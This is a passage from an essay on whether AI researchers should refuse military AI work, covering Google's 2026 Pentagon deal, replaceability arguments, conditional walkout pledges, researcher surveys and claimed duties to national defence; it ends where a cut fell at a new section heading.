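The size of the contracts explains little. Greene reportedly told staff that Maven was worth $9 million, though leaked emails suggested that Google expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* puts the 2026 contract at $200 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so even the 2026 contract would be worth only about 0.05% of that. Google also gave up its chance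 of a $10 billion contract in 2018, although it may not have expected to win. It may have valued the 2026 deal as a route to much bigger government business, but that is a guess.

Rival suppliers are a better explanation, though they were not new. The Pentagon found other companies to continue Maven after Google decided to leave. In 2026 it was replacing Anthropic, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials expected to finish moving classified work to other companies' models by October. Both times, Google could have reasoned that the Pentagon would get the technology anyway.

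In 2018 Google took most of the public criticism for Maven, while in 2026 it was one of several companies accepting similar terms. Crider's reference to a consortium suggests that Google found this useful. A protest that works by embarrassing a company is less effective when its competitors are doing the same thing. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" had seen this problem, but OpenAI signed its agreement before they could unite the companies.

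Government pressure had also increased. No official threatened to blacklist Google for leaving Maven, but by April 2026 its managers had seen the government blacklist Anthropic, and the Pentagon had given AI contractors until 8 July to accept any lawful use of their systems. Turner thinks the Justice Department's ongoing antitrust cases against Google also made it more vulnerable. This pressure probably explains why Google accepted such permissive terms. It explains less well why Google wanted military business at all, because the company had dropped its weapons rule a year earlier and was already supplying Gemini for the Pentagon's unclassified platform. Google has not said that it signed out of fear, so how much the threat mattered is still a guess.

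Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, blames the job market. She told Fortune that layoffs have weakened tech workers and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers. Her explanation is plausible for engineers in general but less so for leading AI researchers. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people. OpenAI's safety team approached Turner after he left, and Pichai tried to persuade Dean to stay.

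The 2026 protest was also smaller. Four thousand people signed in 2018, nearly 5 per cent of Alphabet's workforce of about 85,000, while a thousand signed in 2026, about 0.5 per cent of roughly 190,000. Some employees may not have signed because they feared for their jobs, especially after the firings of 2024, and others may have come to accept military work since Russia invaded Ukraine. No published survey of Google's staff shows how much each of these reasons mattered.

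Secrecy reduced the numbers too. Laura Nolan's source at DeepMind said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal or even of the letter, because management never announced the negotiations. Nolan added that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. But Google had kept quiet about Maven as well, so secrecy alone can't have been decisive.

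The signers of the April 2026 letter had less leverage than the Maven protesters because of timing. The protesters found out about the Maven contract when it had about a year left, so they could target a renewal that Google was free to decline. The 2026 signers had no upcoming renewal decision to target, and the new contract is reportedly open-ended.

The kind of work probably mattered at least as much. Maven was a separate project that needed engineers to build things for it, so they could refuse. The classified deal mainly gives the Pentagon access to Gemini, so most engineers who object have no military task to turn down.

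Google's behaviour early in 2026 fits this explanation. On 11 February it withdrew from the $100 million drone-swarm contest, less than three weeks after submitting a proposal. It told the Pentagon that it lacked the resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The withdrawal came before any of the year's big letters, so they cannot have caused it. Google still refused a project plainly about controlling armed or unarmed drones in war, even after deleting its rule against weapons. Two and a half months after withdrawing, it agreed to supply a general-purpose model for any lawful use, including uses that its reviewers would never see.

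## Does refusing matter if someone else will do the work?

When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Likewise, if a laboratory can fill a post within weeks, a researcher who turns it down may give up a salary without changing anything else. One reason Hans Bethe gave for returning to work on the hydrogen bomb was that someone else would do it if he didn't.

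### The replacement argument

The argument that refusing makes no difference is most persuasive when it grants nearly everything to those who object to the work. Suppose a military AI project is harmful, and the world would be better off if nobody worked on it. The project offers a researcher a job, and other applicants who are just as good are waiting. If she refuses, one of them takes the job and the system is ready on the same day. She loses the pay and any influence over the design. Her replacement may also be less careful, in which case her refusal makes things slightly worse.

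MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, applies this reasoning to careers. He thinks people should compare what happens if they take a job with what would happen if they didn't. On that basis, somebody who takes a well-paid job in a controversial industry and donates much of the money may do more good than a charity worker, partly because another person would have done the industry job anyway. MacAskill considers the objections that such a career harms people and compromises the worker's integrity. He also argues that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, so the argument is not only for people who judge actions purely by their results.

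However, a recruiter cannot consistently tell a researcher both that the country needs her skills and that her refusal would change nothing because someone else would do the work. If the next applicant would do the job equally well, the country gains almost nothing by hiring this researcher instead.

### What the weapons scientist leaves out

The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave the classic reply in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover points out that a contract killer could use the same excuse.

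Glover thinks the common response, "What if everyone did that?", fails because the answer depends on how one describes the action. If all biologists worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But the scientist can describe his action more fully, as taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in exactly that position did the same, the results would be no worse than if they had all refused.

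Glover has more hope for the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful work, while his replacement might not have chosen useful work anyway. His refusal may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he will have to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts he could keep this habit out of the rest of his life.

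These effects are real but not guaranteed. Glover imagines a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and hardly any chance of other work. In that case, taking the weapons job might be better on balance than refusing it. The side effects also depend on whether anyone hears about the refusal. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, his colleagues did not know his real reason, so his departure could not influence them in this way.

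Some people would refuse even if they were certain it made no difference. Glover calls their rule the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Lise Meitner seems to have felt this way about the atomic bomb. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that the refuser can avoid doing wrong himself. In a case he takes from Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. Williams thought it was not obvious that the visitor should accept. Glover thinks that if the visitor cannot bring himself to shoot, we can admire him and still believe he made the wrong choice.

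His criticism is strong when refusing clearly makes things worse, as in the prisoners' case. It is weaker when the outcome is the same either way, because the refuser can then avoid taking part without making anyone else worse off. Most researchers who turn down a military AI job are probably closer to the second case. Even Glover, who prefers to judge by consequences, writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

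### A project of 1,000 researchers

The replacement argument assumes that an employer can replace all of the lost work. Suppose a project has 1,000 researchers who contribute equally, and 100 of them refuse to continue. If replacements and remaining colleagues do 80 per cent of the work those 100 would have done, the project loses 2 per cent of its total work, which is the remaining 20 per cent of the refusers' 10 per cent share.

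In general, the loss is the refusers' share of the work multiplied by the fraction of that work that nobody else takes over. The share can be much larger than a tenth if the refusers have scarce skills. If each of those 100 people produces five times the project's average, together they do half of the work.

| Work replaced | Refusers do 10% of the work (average output) | Refusers do 30% (three times average) | Refusers do 50% (five times average) |
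|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% lost | 1.5% lost | 2.5% lost |
| 80% | 2% lost | 6% lost | 10% lost |
| 50% | 5% lost | 15% lost | 25% lost |
| 20% | 8% lost | 24% lost | 40% lost |

If lost work slows the project in proportion, a 2 per cent loss delays a five-year project by about five weeks, and a 40 per cent loss by more than three years. Scarce researchers are usually both more productive and harder to replace, so real cases tend to lie near the top left or the bottom right of the table.

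Adding up individual contributions can also understate the loss when several people leave. If only ten people on a staff of 1,000 know how to keep a very large training run from failing, and all ten leave, the rest may have to wait while someone learns. General Groves faced this problem in early 1943, and Alex Turner's appeal to Jeff Dean at Google relied on the same kind of scarcity.

Each replacement also leaves a job that another person may fill, and so on down a chain. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". If the project's new staff come from other military laboratories, the country's military research loses more than 2 per cent of one project. If they come from medical AI, hospitals may bear part of the loss.

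The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours once promoted the replacement argument but later warned readers against relying on it too much. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) argues that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, and that showing otherwise takes detailed analysis. It suggests that applicants ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire them. A military laboratory might not answer candidly, but a researcher could find out how long similar posts have stayed empty.

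### When a small share matters

Many researchers would give a different excuse, that their own part is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer who makes a targeting system slightly better is responsible for a small share of what it does. This reasoning does not settle the case where somebody else would have made the same improvement.

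Some outcomes change only when enough people act. Glover's example is an election, where a candidate who falls one vote short loses completely. A project might survive 199 departures but collapse at the 200th. Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people together cause a bad result although no individual seems to make a difference. He answers that if there is a threshold, each person has some chance of being the one who crosses it.

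Suppose a researcher on the thousand-person project thinks it equally likely that any number of her colleagues, from 0 to 999, will leave. She has a one in 1,000 chance of being the 200th to leave, which would stop the whole project. On average, that chance is worth as much as removing a thousandth of the project for certain. But if she is confident that only about ten colleagues will leave, her chance of being the 200th is practically zero, and Kagan's answer gives her little reason to leave unless her expectations of them change.

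### How a conditional pledge changes the risk

A conditional pledge binds its signers only if enough others also sign. A researcher has reason to sign if the chance that enough people sign, multiplied by her net gain from joining a successful action, is greater than what she would lose by signing.

Suppose she values taking part in a successful walkout at ten months' pay and expects it to cost her four months' pay in lost wages and the risk of dismissal, leaving a net gain of six months' pay. Signing costs her the equivalent of half a month's pay, mainly because her name might leak. She should sign if she thinks the pledge has more than about an 8 per cent chance of reaching its threshold (0.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.083). If the organisers published names immediately, and that raised the cost of signing to three months' pay, the chance would have to be more than 50 per cent.

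Walking out first is much riskier, because a company can easily dismiss one person. Suppose she loses eight months' pay if nobody follows and, as before, gains six months' pay if enough colleagues do. She then gains on average only if the chance that they follow is above about 57 per cent (8/14). With the pledge, she can commit when she is much less confident that the others will join, because she doesn't have to act until they have signed too.

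A conditional pledge can also recruit people whom an ordinary protest would miss. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot alone, another will join once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first person riots. A researcher who also waits for two others could still sign a pledge that takes effect only at 100 names, because she would then be acting with 99 others.

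If the pledge would reach its threshold without her, the signer can keep her job and still benefit from a slower AI race. She therefore has to value taking part for its own sake, or think that her absence would burden the others. Glover contrasts pushing a car uphill, where anyone who stops makes the work harder for the rest, with voting, where staying at home doesn't make voting harder for anyone. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his paper, adds that free-riding may be unfair even when it burdens nobody. A walkout is more like pushing the car, because a company can dismiss 300 people more easily than 600.

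### The walkout proposal of May 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online in May 2026, proposed such a pledge. Researchers would promise to stop work on improving AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier AI company signed. The author left both numbers open and hoped someone else would organise the pledge. The author was mainly concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, rather than military contracts.

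Signers could take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. Doing only safety research is legally risky in the United States, where labour law generally does not protect employees who stay at work and refuse part of their duties. A full walkout might not be protected either if its purpose was to change what the company builds rather than the signers' own working conditions.

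The proposal starts with a survey to find out whether any version of the pledge would attract enough people. If so, a website would collect real names and check where each person works, but keep the names secret unless the pledge reached its threshold. It would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the companies. That would give employees some idea of their counterparts' views, as "We Will Not Be Divided" tried to do, without exposing anyone.

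Secrecy makes it harder to check that signers are genuine. A work email address is the obvious way to verify employment, but employers can monitor their own email systems, and the author sees no way to do this without risk. The website would also have to remove people who change jobs or withdraw. Otherwise, it might announce that the pledge had reached its threshold when it had not. Even with an accurate count, nothing would force signers to walk out. If a third of them stayed at work on the day of the walkout, the others would face more risk than they had accepted, and their names would already be public.

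Being fired would hurt some signers more than others. The author notes that about two-thirds of leading AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad. Some are now citizens or permanent residents, but those on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Chinese researchers might also face government scrutiny. People who work directly for the US government could hardly take part, because federal employees may not strike and a military officer who walks out can be court-martialed.

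The plan's main weakness is that it requires every company to reach N. It lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven did would be only 8 per cent. Leaving out Alibaba and DeepSeek would raise it to 17 per cent. The true chances are not independent, because high numbers at one company could encourage people at another.

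Including so many companies makes sense, since a walkout at only some of them would help the rest. One commenter estimated that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause without them would let them take the lead. A lower threshold would be easier to reach but would make the walkout less useful to the people taking part.

The proposal would require people to trust a website with their careers, which is a lot to ask, and nobody is known to have launched it. The survey would still be worth doing because researchers would say what they are prepared to give up, while most existing surveys record only what worries them.

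### What "Pacing the Frontier" revealed

Two months later, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. It bound nobody, but anyone planning a conditional pledge can use its list of signers as evidence of how many people share a concern and where they work.

A launch-day copy of the signatory list of *Pacing the Frontier*, dated 28 July, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an estimate from the evening of the launch that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz adds that a much larger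 share of the best-known researchers signed, and that xAI was conspicuously missing.

If everyone who signed the letter had signed the May pledge instead, with N set at 50, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have met the threshold, but xAI would have fallen short and the walkout would not have gone ahead. Presumably far fewer people are willing to stop work than to sign a request.

Signing the request carried little risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the request's wording. Even so, 267 of the launch-day signers, nearly a quarter, kept their names off the public list. Some may value their privacy, but if many feared for their careers over a request that their chief executives supported, a walkout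 would be much harder to organise.

The signers also disagreed about what they wanted. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Mowshowitz praises the wording for letting people with different views sign. This wording helped collect signatures, but a pledge to stop work would have to say when and for how long, and some of these signers would probably drop out.

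Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do. If that is right, a conditional promise is not enough, because a company would be tempted to break it once its rivals had stopped. But many of the signers' comments suggest that they would be willing to slow down if others did but are afraid of doing so alone. A conditional pledge suits that situation well. Researchers may be closer to it than their employers, since a researcher who keeps working while colleagues stop does not gain a rival's customers.

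### How many researchers would take the job?

The replacement rate depends partly on how many qualified people are willing to do military work. The best-known survey is now old. In 2020 Georgetown's CSET surveyed 160 American AI professionals about Pentagon-funded projects. CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine* reports that 38 per cent felt positive about working on them, nearly 40 per cent felt neutral and just under a quarter felt negative, with only 7 per cent extremely negative.

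CSET sent the survey to several thousand people and few replied, so the sample is small and may not be representative. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, although the large neutral group suggests they did not dominate. The survey also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the war on Iran and the any-lawful-use contracts, which could all have changed people's minds.

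Willingness to do military work varies with the task. In CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, 59 per cent of respondents chose causing harm as the most convincing reason to decline Pentagon work. Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers drawn from defence contractors, Silicon Valley companies and computer science graduates. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. More than two-thirds of each group regarded cyberattacks as a critical threat to the United States, so many engineers who dislike lethal uses might still be willing to work on cyber defence.

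Researchers who publish at the leading conferences were more hostile to weapons work. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 of them for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics. They had little trust in national militaries. The survey covered what respondents thought researchers should do, not whether they would take a job themselves.

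Newer figures on this question are hard to find. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and concluded that they found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its slow and complicated contracting. That helps explain why companies replace one another so readily, but executives may not share their engineers' views. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers about their hopes and concerns for AI. A future survey of that size could settle much of the uncertainty by asking which military projects researchers would accept.

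The older surveys suggest that a laboratory could fairly easily replace someone who refuses to work on logistics software. It would have more trouble replacing someone who refuses to work on autonomous weapons, especially if it needed one of the few leading researchers. The eighteen physicists who signed the Göttingen declaration were similarly hard to replace in West Germany.

### As AI does more of the research

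AI systems may increasingly do the work that scientists refuse to do. Axios reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. In September the company estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers only one company, but even half that share would be a big increase in six months.

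AI's effect on refusal depends on whether its work continues after people leave. If it does, the 100 refusers in the original example can withhold only part of the 74 per cent of the work that people do. With 80 per cent of the refusers' work replaced, the project loses about 1.5 per cent of its total work instead of 2 per cent. If AI tools also help the remaining staff to replace 90 per cent, the loss falls to about 0.7 per cent.

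The result is different if the AI's work depends on a few supervisors. Suppose AI systems run most of the experiments, but twenty people decide which ones to run and check the results. If ten of them leave and nobody else can do their job, half of the research could stop. Organisers would also have far fewer people to persuade. But a government determined to continue would need to find only ten willing experts, and could choose all twenty for their loyalty from the start.

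Leading specialists may therefore keep their bargaining power for some time, while large walkouts by ordinary engineers become less effective. According to the May proposal, companies still needed their researchers, but the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending. A secret pledge with a threshold at every company could easily take a year or more to organise, and by then the companies may no longer need many of the people who signed it.

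## Do researchers have a duty to help their country build powerful AI?

Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, so they can't decide whether to join a military project just by saying that somebody else would do the work. They also have to consider whether they owe that work to their country.

People who argue for a duty often show only that military AI work is permissible or admirable, which doesn't make it wrong for a researcher to work on cancer instead. An argument for a duty also has to explain why a researcher owes the country this kind of help, when other citizens meet their obligations by paying taxes, obeying the law and sitting on juries.

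### A hostile state may get there first

Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his deputy, Nicholas Zamiska, make the best-known case for a duty in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They write that Silicon Valley's engineering elite has an "affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". They want these engineers to preserve the advantage that the United States and its allies hold over their adversaries, which they fear will be lost without AI weapons.

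In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of the book. It drew 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The fifth point is that somebody will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, so what matters is who builds them and why. According to the same point, adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates".

OpenAI made a related argument in a letter to Congress on 26 May. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called frontier AI systems strategic assets that shape the balance of power, and warned that America's lead "cannot be taken for granted". He asked for public investment in a dedicated government supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff, which he compared to the country's emergency oil reserve. OpenAI could expect to supply some of the models that would run on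 this infrastructure. Lehane doesn't claim that individual researchers owe the state anything.

A physicist appeals directly to scientists in *America’s Technologists Face a Defining National Security Moment* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. The physicist says that a technological competition that recently looked like a five-year problem has become "an urgent 18-month national security sprint", and that many of the people who could help win it work in university physics departments and start-ups.

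One objection is that people often misjudge how close a rival is, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did with Germany. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years on controlling advanced AI before resigning, warns in *Principles for the AGI Race* against racing "your own shadow", which means speeding up because a race feels close without checking whether it is. He thinks anyone who wants to race China should consult, and keep consulting, people who track the construction of Chinese data centres. He adds that a competitor close behind may have kept up by copying the leader, in which case it may not be able to overtake.

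Supporters can reply that a government can't wait for certainty, because if it underestimates a rival, it may be unable to catch up. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) describes a dilemma in which a state that develops a disruptive military technology risks causing unjust harm, while a state that abstains risks being vulnerable to rivals who accept that risk.

This is a good reason for a government to have a programme, and for researchers to be free to join it. It creates a duty for a particular researcher only if the threat is serious, the project would reduce it, and the project would struggle without that person. Such a researcher would be like the only strong swimmer on a beach where a child is drowning, but most AI researchers are not in that position.

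### A debt to the country

Karp and Zamiska also argue that engineers owe the state for making their industry possible. Their evidence is mostly historical. Fairchild, an early Silicon Valley chip company, belonged to a firm that built equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. For a time after the Second World War, factories in Santa Clara County made all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. The Air Force supported the psychologist Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper on how people and computers might work together. Karp and Zamiska write that today's engineers enjoy the protection of the American armed forces but are "responsible for none of its costs". That is an exaggeration because engineers pay taxes, although few serve in the military.

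Some of the technologists in Detachment 201, the Army's unit of executives who serve as part-time officers, describe a more personal debt. Sankar writes that his father grew up in a mud hut in India and that "America gave him—and me—a life". Sampson reports that Serkan Piantino, who joined in June 2026, said people with the right experience "have a duty to offer their service". The blogger scholarstage goes further in *Book Notes*, concluding from Karp and Zamiska's book that the nation should demand loyalty from those who prosper most in it.

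The philosopher Robert Nozick replied to arguments of this kind in 1974 with a well-known example. Your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day each. You have enjoyed the music and stories, but you never agreed to the scheme. Nozick thought you had no obligation to give up a day when your turn came. Most engineers likewise never asked for the Cold War contracts that built up their industry.

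Defenders of the debt can answer that national defence differs from music because nearly everyone needs it, and a country can't protect some residents while leaving out their neighbours, so fairness requires everyone to contribute. I find this convincing, but it supports a duty to pay a fair share, which most people do through taxes. Palantir's sixth point, that national service should be a universal duty so that everyone shares the risk and cost of the next war, fits this argument better than the claim about engineers does. That duty would apply to plumbers as well as engineers, and a country could let people fulfil it by working in a hospital.

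The debt argument also applies to every country. China paid for the education of many of its AI researchers, so they would owe China their help for the same reason. If researchers on both sides meet this obligation by building weapons, both countries may end up less safe. Karp and Zamiska partly avoid this problem by adding that the West deserves support because it protects individual rights against the state. But then the duty depends on whether the state still protects those rights, which a researcher has to judge.

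Palantir has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells software to armed forces and competes for engineers. *Our Straussian Techocracy*, published in Liberties, remarks that the book sometimes reads like "a very long recruiting brochure". The argument could still be right, but the work engineers supposedly owe their country closely resembles the work Palantir offers them.

### Elected governments should decide on defence

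The third argument is that scientists have no right to decide how a democracy defends itself. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, told Fortune (2026) that such decisions belong "in the hands of the people". He said that anyone who wants defence companies to set limits beyond the law is asking for a "corporatocracy". Leamer (2026), who runs an AI advocacy group, writes that the officials who decide on the use of force "answer to voters" and that private contractors do not.

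Palantir argues that Americans have a duty to supply their troops even while they debate whether to send them abroad. If a Marine asks for a better rifle, the company says, Americans should build it, and the same goes for software.

However, a government can have the authority to decide something without anyone having a duty to volunteer for it. Voters may decide to build a motorway, but no engineer has to apply for the job. When a democracy wants to compel people to serve, it can pass a conscription law, usually with exemptions and a right of appeal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepted the government's authority in a statement quoted in OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), writing that the Department of War, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He still refused two uses of Claude, and the department remained free to buy from someone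 else.

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, has called for more government oversight of AI for years, but he opposes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and asks whether that makes him a hypocrite. It doesn't, because a government can forbid companies to do dangerous things without being entitled to make them do whatever it wants.

The best reply is that if nearly everyone able to build a defence system refuses, they effectively veto the voters' decision to have one. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), Jai Galliott, an ethicist who has worked for armed forces, argues that it can be wrong for a designer to refuse something that everyone else has approved and requires of him. But John Forge, a philosopher of science, thinks that a moral person doesn't design weapons at all.

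Galliott's condition is hard to meet. Voters rarely choose candidates for their policies on targeting software, and secrecy hides much of what the government does with AI. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) proposes new laws against military uses the public finds unacceptable, and stronger legal protections around government procurement. Clear laws would give researchers more reason to trust a project, so they would have less reason to impose their own limits.

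Even people who favour deferring to the government tend to make exceptions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we have to trust in the democratic process", quoted in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* The same week, he pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he believes such surveillance violates the constitution, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). I think he was right to make an exception, but it means he also relies on his own judgement at some point.

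### Careful people do more good inside

Galliott thinks the more power and skill people have, the more they ought to do about a problem. A designer who withdraws may leave the work to a less reputable manufacturer, and correcting a bad weapon later is difficult and expensive. He suggests that a careful designer could program a missile to call off its attack when it recognises the Red Cross symbol, or an autonomous weapon to store the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites and avoid them. Software could also record who was responsible for each decision.

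These are worthwhile features, but the designer may not get to decide whether a weapon includes them or whether the armed forces leave them on. Saunders's time at OpenAI shows that a careful employee can have some influence, but only a limited amount. When the company was drafting rules for dangerous models, the first version did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it had rated a "Critical" risk to humanity. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI then promised not to release models in its two highest risk categories unless it could reduce the danger.

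That was an achievement for a few employees, but the chief executive still decided whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the advisory group. Saunders writes that people in power ignored his other ideas, and that many or all of those who had spoken up later left. His account covers one company and he is an unhappy former employee, but the promise he describes is some evidence against his own view that OpenAI did not listen.

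Galliott would reply that an employer that overrules careful designers should change how it treats them. He wants manufacturers to let designers refuse certain projects without fear of reprimand, and governments to step in if manufacturers fail to regulate themselves. Where those protections exist, the argument for working inside is fairly strong. It is much weaker for a junior engineer with no say over the design, and it gives nobody a reason to stay after losing their influence.

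### Complicity in foreseeable harm

Forge starts from the principle that harming people is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm, and he applies the same test to providing the means to harm. Making T-34 tanks for the Soviet army during the Second World War could pass this test, because the army needed them to fight the Germans. But a weapon's design remains available after the war it was meant for. The Soviet Union used T-34s against protesters in East Germany in 1953 and against the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Forge concludes that designers can never have good reason to think every use of their weapons will be justified, because they can't foresee all those uses.

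The usual justification for weapons research is that it helps countries defend themselves and deter attacks. Forge (2014) answers that the harms of this research continue into the future in ways nobody can know. In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge adds that no weapon is inherently defensive, so no weapons research is purely defensive.

Galliott objects that Forge's reasoning would rule out designing cars, since cars also kill people. Forge answers by distinguishing what a thing is for from what else people can do with it. A lorry is for carrying goods, so its designer is not responsible if a terrorist drives it into a crowd. But an assault rifle is for killing or injuring people, so its designer is responsible for providing a means to do so, even if not for each later death.

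This distinction limits how far Forge's argument applies to AI. Software that selects targets is like the rifle, but a general-purpose model such as Gemini is more like the lorry, so someone who trained it before its maker had any military contract did not do weapons research in Forge's sense. Still, an engineer who keeps improving the model after the company has sold it to the Pentagon can foresee military use, and so has less of an excuse than the lorry's designer.

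Forge's argument has two weaknesses. First, the good a weapon will do is as hard to predict as the harm. A new air-defence system may protect cities for decades in wars that nobody expects, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that building it is wrong. Second, Forge also needs to claim that people are to blame for the harm they cause but not for harm they fail to prevent. Galliott rejects this claim, and I think he is right. If an engineer could easily have protected a city from missiles and chose not to, most people would want a good explanation.

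Forge asks everyone to abstain, but people in a peaceful country can't make an aggressor abstain too. He says the world would be better if everyone accepted a ban on AI weapons. That may be true, but researchers have to decide what to do when many people won't accept one.

Complicity is still a serious reason to refuse particular projects. It is strongest when the weapon is hard to aim at soldiers alone, or when the likely user has a record of attacking civilians. In those cases a designer can foresee the harm quite well, and can justify refusing without Forge's argument about the distant future.

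### Joining a race can create it

In the manifesto *Quantum Scientists for Disarmament*, physicists argue that governments justify massive rearmament by claiming that war is sometimes inevitable, and that this claim can become self-fulfilling. Political scientists call a similar process the security dilemma. One country builds weapons to protect itself. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are defensive and builds some too, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. AI may make this worse because outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is for.

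The physicists exaggerate when they write that "Weapons have never been built not to be used." Countries have built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads since 1945 and have not exploded any of them in war. Palantir exaggerates in the other direction. It credits American power with nearly a century without a military conflict between great powers, but American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953.

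Supporters of building powerful AI object that restraint by one side may achieve nothing. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for assurances that Russia later broke. Ukraine never fully controlled those weapons, so the case is an imperfect test, but it has made many people doubt that disarming keeps a country safe.

Saunders replies that a country has other choices besides racing and giving up. It can negotiate, which takes few resources compared with racing. It can also ease immigration for a rival's best researchers, much as the United States benefited from physicists who fled Europe, or try to shift the competition towards safety and reliability. He even considers sabotage, though only by governments and only against a reckless rival, and he does not endorse it today.

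These alternatives are a good reason to try diplomacy before a crash programme. They matter less to an individual researcher, who usually has no say over negotiations or visas. One engineer joining such a programme is unlikely to alarm a foreign government, but a public pledge by thousands of leading researchers to build AI for national advantage might.

### Losing control over how others use the work

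Scientists who hand over a powerful technology usually lose control of it. Saunders cites Szilard and Einstein, who could choose whether to write to Roosevelt but later had no power over how the bomb was used. He concludes that people should not give power to anyone who can't be held accountable.

One objection is that scientists give up even more control when they publish a method openly, because any army can then use it. A researcher who works for a single elected government at least knows who will use the work first.

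Scientists who publish can reply that their rivals, critics and defenders all get the method at the same time, while a secret project gives one state an advantage that outsiders may not know about. They can add that they do not adapt the method for a weapon themselves. This reply is only partly convincing, because the states that gain most from an open method are often those with the most money and computing power to apply it.

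So the loss of control is a better reason for researchers to negotiate terms before starting than to refuse all military work. It is also a reason to prefer customers whom courts, legislatures and journalists can examine.

### Obligations to people in other countries

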